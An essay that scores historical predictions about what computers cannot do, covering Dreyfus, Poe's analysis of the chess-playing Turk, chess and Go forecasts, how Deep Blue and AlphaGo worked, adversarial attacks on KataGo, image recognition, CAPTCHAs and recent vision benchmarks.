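On the circle, he gave the equations x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, yet a schoolchild can find that x is 100 and y is 1. Programmers also routinely define things in terms of themselves. The factorial of 4 is 4 times the factorial of 3, and so on down to the factorial of 0, which is 1. A definition of "danger" could work the same way. These examples show that Dreyfus's circle need not be vicious, but not that a good definition of danger exists. The factorial works because each step brings the calculation closer to a fixed stopping point. A chess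 program stops after looking a set number of moves ahead and then scores the position, so how well it plays depends partly on how good the scoring is.

Dreyfus also gave an example that anyone could check, the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the short strokes at their ends. He wrote that a machine scanning the figure point by point would register the lines as equal. Papert replied that some existing programs made the same mistake as people, because a program that looks for a line must also examine the space around it.

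Papert thought the deeper fault was that Dreyfus ignored quantities, and he joked that Dreyfus recognised "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Dreyfus had explained why computers played checkers well and chess badly by saying that a checkers program could explore every possibility up to twenty moves deep. Even with only five legal moves a turn, fewer than the real average, that is about 95 trillion sequences, and Papert reckoned that a game played this way would take centuries. Without this contrast between checkers and chess, the difference between Areas III and IV looks like one of degree. Dreyfus had also drawn conclusions about all digital computers from small, error-ridden programs running on the machines of the field's first decade.

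Papert expected a truly intelligent system to be very large, and later events support him. But he also dismissed as romantics the researchers who hoped intelligence would emerge from randomly connected machines that organised themselves. Neural networks, whose training usually starts from random weights, are much closer to those machines than to the programs Papert was defending.

### The later books

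Dreyfus expanded the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972. Brey sets out the assumptions Dreyfus attributed to symbolic AI: that the mind works by applying formal rules to symbols, that people can express all knowledge in such rules, and that the world consists of independent elements the rules can describe. In the 1972 edition, Dreyfus admitted that Mac Hack had beaten him, "a rank amateur". He wrote that the program had since stopped improving, and that this was what one would expect given the limitations of digital computers.

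In 1976 and 1977 a program from Northwestern University won two chess tournaments, the second against experts and strong amateurs. In an introduction written for the 1979 edition, Dreyfus called the results unexpected and said that a world-champion program was possible in principle because chess is a narrow domain. He still expected some experts to keep outperforming the best programs in fields where expertise depends on experience.

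By then some researchers were conceding part of Dreyfus's case. He could quote Terry Winograd, who had written one of the most admired programs of the period, as agreeing that AI was in some ways like alchemy. Winograd added that the alchemists' experiments had supplied the data for chemistry.

Dreyfus introduced the third edition, *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), as "a view of a bygone period of history". He wrote that symbolic AI had failed, although nobody had proved it impossible, and in 2007 he said that he had won.

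Dreyfus was much less pleased with the neural networks that had replaced symbolic AI. He welcomed them as evidence against his old opponents, pointing out that a computer simulating a network did not work as Newell and Simon had described. But he thought a network would have to share much of human structure and human concerns before it could generalise as people do, and wrote that networks were probably "getting [their] deserved chance to fail".

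### Scoring the 1965 paper

Dreyfus's claim can be read first as one about method, that programs of hand-written rules would not get far in Areas II and IV. On this reading, he was right about Area II. Rule-based programs never translated or recognised objects as well as people do, largely for the reasons he gave, which were that there were too many relevant facts to list and that their relevance depended on context. He deserves a good deal of credit for saying so when the leaders of the field expected the opposite.

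Dreyfus's claim about methods held up less well in Area IV. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied on search and hand-made scoring, the approach whose limits Dreyfus thought he had identified. That approach fell short in Go until programs combined search with trained networks.

Dreyfus's claim, however, was specifically about digital computers. In a footnote to the 1965 paper, he wrote that machines able to handle Area II "could not be digital computers". In another paper, which Papert quotes, he explained that he was arguing only that intelligent behaviour "cannot be exhibited by a certain kind of computer: the digital computer". Read this way, the forecast has failed. Neural networks on ordinary digital chips now translate, recognise distorted images and solve loosely defined problems, and AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove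 for decades.

Dreyfus's claim about Area II failed, but it was right about the methods of its day. His claim about chess also failed, and it doesn't get the same credit because he had considered the method that won.

Dreyfus's mistake was to extend his argument about written rules to digital computers in general. He conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, but ruled this out because nobody knew the brain's equations. That objection applies to copying a brain in chemical detail. It does not apply to a much simpler network whose weights come from training, which does not require knowing those equations. Frank Rosenblatt had proposed such networks in the late 1950s, but the 1965 paper does not mention him. Dreyfus acknowledged in 1992 that a digital computer could simulate them.

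### Shannon's pattern machine

To support his forecast, Dreyfus quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, from a book published in 1962. Shannon felt that efficient machines for translation and pattern recognition "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". Its individual components would not carry out simple, easily described functions, and it would naturally operate "in terms of patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" rather than perform one operation after another on ten-digit numbers, as existing computers did.

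A trained neural network fits much of this description. No programmer assigns a job to any one unit, what the network has learned is spread over a great many weights, and it tends to treat similar inputs alike. But it is not a new type of computer, since the chips that run large networks are still digital, even though they carry out many operations at once. Shannon's machine turned out to be a kind of program, whereas Dreyfus had taken Shannon to be asking for different hardware and had changed his "may" to "must".

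Networks also avoid much of the trouble Dreyfus described. Nobody has to list goldenrod among the facts relevant to a race, because a network trained on enough text can learn the connection between allergies and poor running. Nobody has to define "danger" either. Dreyfus described a backgammon program that used a network to judge positions. It reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself, with no expert to tell it which moves were correct or what a position was worth. He called the general approach a small step in the right direction, but suspected that backgammon might not require accurate generalisation.

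The regress is harder to dismiss. Dreyfus had accepted in 1965 that a programmer could end it by deciding what was essential. In 1992 he argued that people still do this when they train a network on examples, because whoever chooses the good examples supplies the intelligence. The backgammon program learned only from the results of its games, without anyone choosing examples for it. Dreyfus replied that the rules of a game define success, whereas ordinary life has no simple, objective measure of it.

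## Chess and Go

The rules of a game determine who has won, so claims that no machine could beat a good player are easier to check than most. Dreyfus expected digital computers to make little progress at both chess and Go, and many people who had never read him thought the same. Computers now beat the best human players at both games. They reached that level mainly through search in chess and learned pattern recognition in Go, so each game tests a different sceptical argument.

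### Poe and the Turk

In 1769 the Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen built the Turk, a figure in Turkish dress that sat behind a cabinet of machinery and appeared to play chess. By the 1830s the showman Johann Maelzel was exhibiting it in American cities. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Debunking the Mechanical Turk Helped Set Edgar Allan Poe on the Path*, it drew so much interest partly because industry was mechanising fast and people wondered how many human functions machines could replace. Edgar Allan Poe watched it several times in Richmond, and in 1836 he correctly argued in the Southern Literary Messenger that a man was hiding inside.

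Poe drew some of his evidence from watching the Turk closely. Its shoulder stirred about two seconds before its arm moved. If the opponent took back his move in that interval, the arm stayed still, even when Maelzel had his back turned. Poe inferred that somebody in the cabinet could see the opponent's board.

Poe also argued from the nature of machines. In arithmetic each step follows necessarily from the one before, so he could easily imagine Babbage's machine for calculating tables. In chess no move follows necessarily from any other, and the opponent's choices keep interrupting the sequence. He concluded that only a mind could be directing the Turk. The Turk also sometimes lost, whereas he thought a "pure machine" would always win, because once an inventor had found the principle by which a machine could play chess, extending it to win every game would be no harder than extending it to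 win one. The chess writer batgirl reprints these passages in *E. A. Poe and the Turk*.

The argument from necessity is right about the machine Poe described, which ran through a fixed series of steps and could not respond to an opponent. But a machine can play chess even though one position does not determine the next. It needs a rule for choosing a reply to whatever position comes up, and a computer can store such a rule. By the scoring rules used here, Poe's claim that chess needs a mind failed, but it was right about the methods of its day.

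There is no such excuse for Poe's argument that a machine would always win. A machine that followed every line of play to the end of the game would play perfectly, but there are far too many lines for any machine to do so. Poe ignored the quantities involved, as Dreyfus did with checkers. For decades every chess program lost regularly, and Poe's test would have wrongly implied that each had a man inside.

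### Who could beat the champion

The first computers that played acceptable chess appeared in the 1950s. According to Sports Illustrated's *Let's Go Big Beige Machine* (1977), the chess world held them in contempt until 1976, when the Northwestern University program began winning tournaments against people. But Mikhail Botvinnik, who had been world champion for thirteen years, was writing his own program, and told the magazine that "man is limited, man gets tired".

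In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that programs might one day beat anyone at chess, but that they would not be programs that only played chess. He thought they would be generally intelligent and as temperamental as people, and that one might decline a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. He labelled this a speculation. It is a method claim, since it rules out success by programs that only play chess but allows that other programs might succeed.

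Five years later the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, asked a panel of experts whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, they could not agree, so the panel gave no shared prediction to check against the outcome. Their disagreement does show that informed people still thought "never" was a reasonable answer thirteen years before a computer did it.

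Garry Kasparov, the world champion, was more certain. After winning two games against a forerunner of Deep Blue in 1989, he said that a computer that could beat the world champion could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people, and that this was "impossible" (Hoekenga 2007, *Mind over Machine*). In an interview with a French games magazine, he said that no machine would ever beat him and asked whether anyone could imagine one writing a novel.

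Kasparov and Hofstadter both assumed that beating the best human chess player takes general intelligence. Hofstadter thought machines might acquire general intelligence, so he expected a machine champion to have interests besides chess. Kasparov thought they never would, so he expected no machine champion. His claim is much stronger than Hofstadter's because it rules out every machine.

In 1968, David Levy, then Scottish chess champion, bet the leading AI researchers John McCarthy and Donald Michie that he would not lose a match to a computer within ten years. He recalled in *The Games Computers Play* (HuffPost UK, 2016) that the £500 stake was more than half a year's salary. He won the bet in Toronto in 1978 against the program CHESS 4.7 (Computer History Museum, *Levy's Bet*), then won a second bet covering five more years.

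Levy never said that a computer could not become world chess champion. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* reprints an interview in which he was certain that one eventually would. He also published an article naming 1997 as the first year in which a program would win a match against a reigning champion. His bet was about a date, and it held until that date passed. He made it after Simon's ten-year prediction of 1957 had expired, and his bet did better because he knew how weak the programs were.

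People could also have measured how quickly the programs were improving. Chess players have numerical ratings, and a player rated 200 points above another wins about 75 per cent of their games. The program Levy beat in 1978 played at about 1850, according to Creative Computing (1984). In September 1983 Belle reached 2203, about 350 points higher than the 1978 program, and became the first program to earn the rank of US Master. Kasparov's rating later peaked at 2851. A straight line through the two computer ratings would have reached that level around the end of 1992, about five years too early. A trend based on two ratings is crude, but this one was a better guide than the panel.

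### How Deep Blue won

Deep Blue's basic method goes back to an article that Claude Shannon published in 1950. A program that follows it does three things:

1. It lists the legal moves in the current position, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to a fixed depth.
2. It gives each position at the end of these lines a score, based on such things as the pieces left, the pawn formation and the number of moves available.
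3. It works backwards from the scores, assuming that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and plays the move whose worst outcome is least bad. Programmers call this *minimax*.

Suppose one move wins a pawn if the opponent misses a threat but loses the queen if he sees it, while another keeps the game level. Minimax scores the first move as losing the queen, so the program plays the second.

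Looking three moves ahead for each player means considering about a billion positions. Shannon therefore thought it impractical to examine them all, and preferred programs that used rules of thumb to pick out a few promising lines, as strong players do. Most early programmers followed his advice. But in a 1960s match played by telegraph, a Moscow program that examined every position to a set depth beat a selective one from MIT. As computers got faster, the exhaustive approach took over.

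Programmers also found ways to skip work without changing the answer. Once a program finds one reply that refutes a move, it doesn't need to examine the others. This shortcut, *alpha-beta pruning*, greatly reduces the search.

Deep Blue had 480 chips designed for chess and could examine Shannon's billion positions in about five seconds. Its scoring system weighed up to 8,000 features of a position. The IBM team set most of them by hand, with advice from several grandmasters. For example, a rook at the end of an open file earned extra credit, but less if an enemy pawn blocked the file, and less still if another piece guarded that pawn. Deep Blue also stored 4,000 opening positions and a table of perfect play for every ending with five or fewer pieces.

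Kasparov beat an earlier version of Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996. In the 1997 rematch he planned to play "anticomputer" chess, building up slow attacks behind his pawns that a program without long-term plans would fail to counter. This worked in the first game. In the second he offered a pawn, expecting the computer to take it as programs usually did, but Deep Blue continued its attack. Kasparov resigned, and the next day chess fans showed that he could have drawn. He began to hint that people had helped the machine, though there was no real evidence. After three draws he made a mistake early in the sixth game and resigned after 19 moves, losing the match 3½–2½.

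Experts disagreed about why Deep Blue won. In *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan credited brute calculation, while Herbert Simon and Toshinori Munakata credited chess knowledge. Simon and Munakata noted that IBM had only doubled the machine's speed between the two matches. After pruning, each extra half-move of depth multiplies the work by four or five, so doubling the speed adds at most half of one half-move. Yet all the grandmasters watching saw a marked change in how the machine played. Their calculation is good evidence that knowledge explains the improvement since 1996. It doesn't show that Deep Blue could have managed without the speed, because the machine still needed to examine billions of positions, far more than a person with the same knowledge does.

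On either account, Kasparov's claim failed. Hofstadter's clearly failed too, because Deep Blue was the kind of program he had ruled out. It could only play chess, and could not explain the game.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, defended part of Hofstadter's idea in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, which he wrote between Kasparov's two matches with Deep Blue. He thought Hofstadter's prediction was far-fetched even in 1979 and considered it thoroughly disproved. He pointed out that Deep Blue could only generate "a next move of extraordinary quality" and could not answer a beginner's question, such as whether a bishop on a black square will ever stand on a white one. But he thought Hofstadter was right in a deeper sense, about the power of stepping outside a game and considering it from a higher level. Davis argued that Kasparov had done this in 1996 to find and exploit Deep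 Blue's weaknesses.

A year later Kasparov tried the same thing and lost. Davis had allowed for this, adding that even if a later program overcame people's ability to abstract within a chess match, a reasoner who can abstract would still be immeasurably more adaptable than one who cannot. That may well be true, but it is a separate claim. Hofstadter said that nobody could become unbeatable at chess without this ability, but IBM's machine beat the champion without it.

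After the match, some critics shifted to other arguments. David Gelernter, a computer scientist at Yale, argued, much as Searle had, that consciousness depends on the brain's materials. That is a meaning claim, so chess results don't bear on it.

### Forecasts about Go

In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, capturing stones by surrounding them and scoring by surrounding territory. The rules are simpler than those of chess, but there are 361 possible first moves, compared with 20 in chess, so the number of continuations grows much faster. It is also harder to judge who is ahead. A chess program can start by counting pieces. Levy pointed out that strong Go players will say one side has "better shape", but can't explain or measure this for a programmer.

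The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing as a codebreaker, wrote in *New Scientist* in 1965 that he expected Go to be harder to program than chess, because its principles of good play were more mysterious and depended more on judgement. He thought that getting a computer to play a reasonable game would require formalising those principles or designing a program that learned.

Shortly after Deep Blue's victory, the science writer George Johnson reported in *The New York Times* on why computers still couldn't beat the best human Go players. The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen player, told him that it might be a hundred years before a computer did so, "maybe even longer". David Fotland, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, said that brute-force search was worthless in Go and that a program would have to play intelligently, as a person does. Johnson himself wrote that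 if a computer beat a human Go champion, it would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as the real thing.

A program first beat one of the world's best players on even terms in March 2016. Measured against that date, some of the forecasts look like this:

| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut | 1997 | Perhaps 100 years or more | About 80 years too late |
| David Levy | After 1994 | About 2035 | About 19 years too late |
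| Hiroshi Yamashita, Go programmer | 2011 | Four years | One year too early |
| Rémi Coulom, Go programmer | 2014 | Perhaps ten years | About eight years too late |
| Michael Bowling, games researcher | 2015 | Five years at most | Right |

Hut and Levy both admitted their mistakes. In Johnson's follow-up article, which the Deccan Herald reprinted in 2016, Hut wrote, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction." Levy said he had not allowed for Demis Hassabis, the founder of the AI company DeepMind, turning his attention to the game. He had reasoned that programmers could not make rapid progress unless they could extract the experts' knowledge. Coulom had told *Wired* that he did not like making predictions, so his ten-year estimate deserves less weight than people later gave it.

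Another story about Go forecasts comes from a June 2012 meeting in San Francisco, where the Association for Computing Machinery celebrated the centenary of Turing's birth. The organisers expected 33 winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, to attend. At one session the moderator asked how long computers would take to beat people at Go, and the audience voted by show of hands as he counted down in steps of ten years. One man said less than ten years, and people laughed. In later retellings this became a poll in which almost all of the world's leading computer scientists were wrong.

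The recording doesn't support that. The vote was open to the whole audience, many of whom never raised a hand, and nobody noted which hands belonged to prizewinners. Viewers who rewatched the recording also disagree about whether "ten years" meant within ten years or about ten years from then. Just before the vote, Ken Thompson, co-creator of Belle, had said that everybody but him had been too optimistic about chess around 1980, which probably made people's estimates longer. The man who said less than ten years was right, but the vote as a whole cannot be scored.

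Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made a broader objection after DeepMind announced its first victory over a professional. He knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on Go, and argued that only a few selected remarks supported the claim that experts had expected it to take another decade. He and others had said publicly beforehand that Coulom was too pessimistic. Bowling gave Brundage the estimate in the table, and specialists at a gathering on game AI had generally agreed that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress.

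The trend supports Brundage up to a point. Go programs had been gaining roughly one stone a year for decades (a stone is the unit of handicap given to the weaker player). By 2012 the best were less than five stones behind the top professionals, and at that rate they would catch up around 2017. Progress then slowed for a while, so a forecast updated in 2014 would have given a later date. The surprise was much smaller for people who had followed the ratings than for people who had thought about what makes Go profound.

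### How AlphaGo joined learning to search

By then Go programs had already dropped exhaustive search. They used *Monte Carlo tree search*, in which a program plays out many sample continuations from the current position and concentrates on the moves that have led to the most wins. By itself this had taken programs to the level of strong amateurs. DeepMind's program AlphaGo added two neural networks. The *policy network* suggests moves and the *value network* estimates who will win. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, and Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* describe how the company built and used them:

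1. Engineers trained the policy network on 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players, adjusting its weights until it predicted the player's next move 57 per cent of the time. The previous record was 44 per cent.
2. The policy network then played against versions of itself. After each game the training procedure shifted its weights to make winning choices more likely, a method called *reinforcement learning*.
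3. The engineers trained the value network on another 30 million positions, this time from games the policy network had played against itself, so that it learned to estimate from any position which side would win.
4. In a real game AlphaGo ran a Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network narrowed the search to a few plausible moves at each turn, and the value network made it unnecessary to follow every line to the end. AlphaGo then played the move that had done best.

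The networks addressed the two difficulties Levy had described. One reduced the number of moves to consider, and the other evaluated positions that experts could not score. Nobody had extracted a definition of good shape from the experts. The training instead used their moves, which they could play without being able to explain.

AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against the best existing programs. Its policy network, without any search, beat programs that searched enormous numbers of positions. The full system examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue. These results are the strongest evidence that learned pattern recognition, and not just faster hardware, made the difference.

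In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0, the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, studied those games and predicted that he would win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst. Fan was not among the top 300 players, so Lee could have beaten the version Fan played. But DeepMind kept training AlphaGo for months afterward, and in March 2016 Lee lost 1–4. He had judged AlphaGo by its earlier games, much as the man in Turing's story judged all machines by the ones he had seen. In 2017 AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0.

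Later that year DeepMind trained a version, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. It started from the rules and learned entirely by playing itself, like the backgammon program Dreyfus had described. It won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

Those who said that brute search would never master Go were right, and no exhaustive program has come close. But they wrongly assumed that only people had an alternative. Johnson had described that alternative as intuitive knowledge, "the hallmark of human intelligence", and had treated a win at Go as evidence of something close to a human mind. In 2016 he wrote that this no longer seemed so true. Hofstadter and Kasparov had made the same mistake about chess, and Johnson had seen them proved wrong. The forecasts by Hut and Levy failed but were right about the methods of their day. Good was closest to right, because he had named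 learning as one of the two possible routes.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, told Johnson that AlphaGo recognised only patterns on Go boards, could not carry its skill over to a similar game with different rules, and needed millions of examples where a person needs a few. She was right about the trained program, but the training method was more general. In 2018 DeepMind used the same procedure to train networks for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, though it had to train each one separately.

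Go programs are now so far ahead of people that organisers give human players handicaps. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game series against KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not calculate during his turns. The Korean journalist 강's *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026) reports that Shin lost the first game badly, then won the second by 4½ points and the third by 11½.

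People can no longer compete with the best Go programs on even terms, so the organisers of Shin Jinseo's series against KataGo set a handicap to give both sides a roughly equal chance, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026). PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, leaves out the handicap and could suggest that people had caught up.

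### Beating strong programs with odd moves

KataGo has another weakness, which Shin does not seem to have used. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues showed that a program that loses to human amateurs could beat KataGo. They trained the program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo, so that it learned whatever worked against that one opponent. The program won 97 per cent of its games against the KataGo network of the time, even when KataGo examined thousands of positions per move.

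According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attacker forms a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then surrounds that ring. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but keeps rating itself as winning, even many moves after its position is lost. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned to do this without a computer's help and beat several of the best programs.

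KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games from such positions. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* They measured KataGo's search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines per move, and put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

- *Training on known attacks.* The December 2023 version of KataGo, which had trained this way, defended well against the original attacker. A retrained attacker beat it in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. After the developer added the new attacks to the training games, yet another attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.
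- *Repeated rounds of attack and defence.* After nine rounds the defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but the last one still won 42 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing, won 81 per cent at 512 visits. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096, so this defence did raise the cost of an attack.
- *A different kind of network.* KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges a large ring. The researchers trained a program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant points directly. It played at about the level of top professionals, and an attacker still beat it in 78 per cent of games.

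They also found an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason. A version of the paper with the same conclusions appeared in 2025. Tseng and colleagues report that another group's network, which mixes the two designs, resists ring attacks better but not completely. KataGo gained support for transformers in 2026, mainly because they play better for the same amount of computing. The failed experiment with a vision transformer gives little reason to expect that this change alone will remove the weakness. No published defence seems to have held against attackers newly trained to beat it.

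This does not change the verdicts on Go, because the people who doubted that computers would beat the best players had ordinary matches in mind, and computers win those. But Go programs have arguably not met Hofstadter's standard of a program that can beat *anyone*, since a person who knows the trick can beat some of the strongest.

The finding also gives Davis some support. People who study the attack can say what is wrong with KataGo's play, teach the attack to a beginner in a few minutes, and recognise a ring of any size or shape. KataGo's networks learned to handle the rings in their training games and then failed on slightly different ones. That looks very much like the missing power of abstraction. Davis's case would be stronger if a person had discovered the weakness by reflecting on the game, but a computer program found this attack, and people understood it afterwards.

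The weakness is not good evidence that Go needs a brain. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining cause is training by self-play, in which a program meets only opponents that share its blind spots, and they suggest training against a wider range of opponents. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the attacker could play as many games as it needed against an opponent that never changed, and no one can practise that way against a human player such as Shin Jin-seo.

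## Seeing and recognising things

A Go program receives the board as 361 points, each black, white or empty. A digital photograph is a grid of numbers recording brightness and colour, and a program has to work out from them that the picture contains a cat. People do this so easily that researchers at MIT underestimated the problem, and in the summer of 1966 they set students to build much of a visual system. Sceptics had a better sense of the difficulty, and Dreyfus counted varied and distorted patterns among the things digital computers could not handle.

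### Why written rules failed

Suppose a programmer writes down that a cat has two pointed ears, whiskers, four legs and a tail. The program must first find an ear among the numbers. It can look for edges, places where neighbouring numbers differ sharply, but shadows and stripes also produce edges, and a black ear against a dark sofa may produce none. The ears change shape in the image when the cat turns its head, and the legs disappear when it curls up. Moving the camera slightly changes almost every number in the grid, even if the cat stays still. The programmer has to add exceptions to each rule to handle such cases, and then further exceptions to those.

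Lists of failed forecasts often include the physicist Satosi Watanabe's 1974 statement that pattern recognition is inductive, and so is "not a logical process or mechanical sorting" that a computer can perform without human aid. Induction here means going from examples to a general category. *Paradigmatic Symbol* (Watanabe, 1974) gives a more specific argument. He held that AI works with abstract symbols, which connect with behaviour only if somebody adds a rule for interpreting them, whereas people think with typical cases, and one particular object, or the memory of it, calls up a flexible range of others. These cases also have a place in a person's values, and Watanabe thought induction depends on both features.

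His point about values rests on the ugly duckling theorem, which he had proved in the 1960s. In the theorem, a property is the group of things that have it. Two swans and a duckling can form eight groups, counting the group of all three and the empty group. Any two of the birds are together in exactly two groups, the pair itself and the group of all three, so the duckling shares as many properties with each swan as the swans share with each other. With n things there are 2^n groups, and any two things share 2^(n−2) of them. The swans resemble each other more than they resemble the duckling only if some properties count for more than others, and logic alone does not determine which ones.

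Philosophers and psychologists had been making a related claim, that people recognise things by their resemblance to typical cases and that no list of traits captures this. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that the things we call games resemble one another in overlapping ways but share no single feature. In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin is, which a checklist for "bird" would not explain.

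### How a network learns features

By the 2000s most engineers had stopped trying to describe objects. They designed detectors for general features, such as the direction of the edges in a small patch, and trained a program to weigh the results. A *convolutional network* learns the detectors as well. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in the picture. For example, a filter might have three rows, each with the weights −1, 0 and 1. On a patch where every pixel has the value 100, each row gives −100 + 0 + 100, so the total is 0. On a patch whose left column is 0 and whose right column is 100, the total is 300. This filter detects edges that are dark on the left and bright on the right, wherever they are in the picture.

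Training on labelled photographs sets the weights in every filter. Filters in the first layer usually come to detect edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine those results, with some units responding to textures and, in still later layers, to parts such as eyes or wheels. Training determines which properties count, a question that Watanabe's theorem left open.

The ImageNet challenge, an annual contest on photographs from the internet, made the difference visible. Programs learned from about 1.2 million images that people had labelled, then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each image, and the error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong.

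| Year | Winner's error, per cent | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2 | Hand-designed features |
| 2011 | 25.8 | Hand-designed features |
| 2012 | 16.4 | Convolutional network |
| 2013 | 11.7 | Convolutional network |
| 2014 | 6.7 | Convolutional network |
| 2015 | 3.6 | Convolutional network |
| 2016 | 3.0 | Convolutional networks |
| 2017 | 2.3 | Convolutional network |

The 2012 network, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, had about 60 million weights. The best entry without a network that year got 26.2 per cent of the images wrong, about the same as the year before.

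People usually compare these figures with a human error rate of 5.1 per cent, which comes from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student at Stanford. He practised on 500 images, then labelled 1,500 test images with the list of categories and example pictures in front of him. A second person, who practised on only 100 images, got 12.0 per cent wrong on a smaller sample. Many of the errors had little to do with eyesight, since the categories include more than a hundred breeds of dog, which an amateur may not know. In 2020 Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues repeated the comparison with five trained people and more careful labels, and found that only the newest networks matched the best of the five. Machines reached the human standard on this task, but probably some years later than the headlines of 2015 suggested.

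Watanabe could still point to the words "without human aid", because people had labelled all those training images. But children also learn the names of things from other people, and later networks needed much less help. In 2021 Mathilde Caron and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet photographs without any labels, by making it produce similar descriptions for different crops of the same picture. This taught it which pictures resemble each other. The researchers used people's labels only afterwards, to name each new photograph according to the labelled photographs with the most similar descriptions. The first guess was right 78.3 per cent of the time.

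Watanabe's claim therefore *failed but was right about the methods of its day*. Programs that worked with symbols did need people to tell them what counted as similar. Taken as a claim about machines, the claim about typical cases gets the same verdict. Lists of traits did fail, and Caron's method classifies by resemblance to examples, without a list. As a description of how people recognise things, that claim has held up well. Watanabe (1980) later called pattern recognition "our mental activity" in *Pattern recognition as conceptual morphogenesis*. Defining it that way turns the claim into a meaning claim, which no error rate can refute.

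### CAPTCHAs

Around 2000, websites needed to keep out programs that opened email accounts by the thousand. In 2003 Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford published the theory of the CAPTCHA, a test that a computer can set and mark, and that most people pass but current programs fail. In their example, Gimpy, users had to type three of seven distorted, overlapping words. They deliberately limited the claim to current programs. They argued that anyone whose program broke the test would have solved a useful problem in AI, so the world would gain whether or not the test held. Websites that relied on the test made the stronger assumption that anything able to read distorted text was a person.

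The same year, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik at Berkeley matched letter shapes against a known list of words and solved an easier one-word version of Gimpy 92 per cent of the time, and Gimpy itself 33 per cent of the time. Two years later, Microsoft researchers found that programs recognised single distorted letters at least as well as people did. Separating the letters was harder for programs, so designers crowded them together. In 2014 Google reported that a network could read the hardest text in its own CAPTCHA with 99.8 per cent accuracy, and it began replacing the text with a tick box, backed by picture puzzles and an analysis of the user's behaviour. In 2024 researchers in Zurich used a program to solve all of the picture puzzles they were given. By then programs could pass the test more reliably than people, who got between 50 and 84 per cent of distorted-text puzzles right in a 2023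 study by Andrew Searles and colleagues.

The assumption built into the product was wrong even about the methods of its day, because Mori and Malik needed only what was available in 2003.

People and programs have since become even harder to tell apart by their responses to pictures. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, three of them visual: estimating colours, detecting objects and predicting where a person would look. They then ran 72,191 tests in which human or AI judges decided whether an answer came from a person. A program does well in these tests by imitating people, so it can do badly by being too accurate.

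### Counting blocks and following lines

Naming the main object in a photograph is only part of seeing. Today's chatbots accept pictures, which one network turns into lists of numbers that the language network processes along with the words. In 2024 Fu, Hu and colleagues introduced BLINK, a set of perception problems that need no special knowledge. The best model, GPT-4V, got 51.26 per cent right, 13 points better than guessing, while people got 95.7 per cent. By January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 87.4 per cent, according to Wizwand's *Visual Perception on Blink 41 (val)*.

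The same month, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) published *BabyVision*, a harder test of the same kind. They drew on developmental tests and textbooks for children under 12 to write 388 questions of 22 types that depend as little as possible on language. Sixteen adults with degrees answered all of them.

| Task | Adults, per cent | Best model in January 2026, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| All 388 questions | 94.1 | 49.7 |
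| Counting stacked blocks | 100 | 20.5 |
| Finding two identical items | 80 | 26.5 |
| Solving a maze | 95 | 30 |
| Saying which points a line connects | 89.5 | 31.6 |
| Continuing a logical pattern | 100 | 67.9 |

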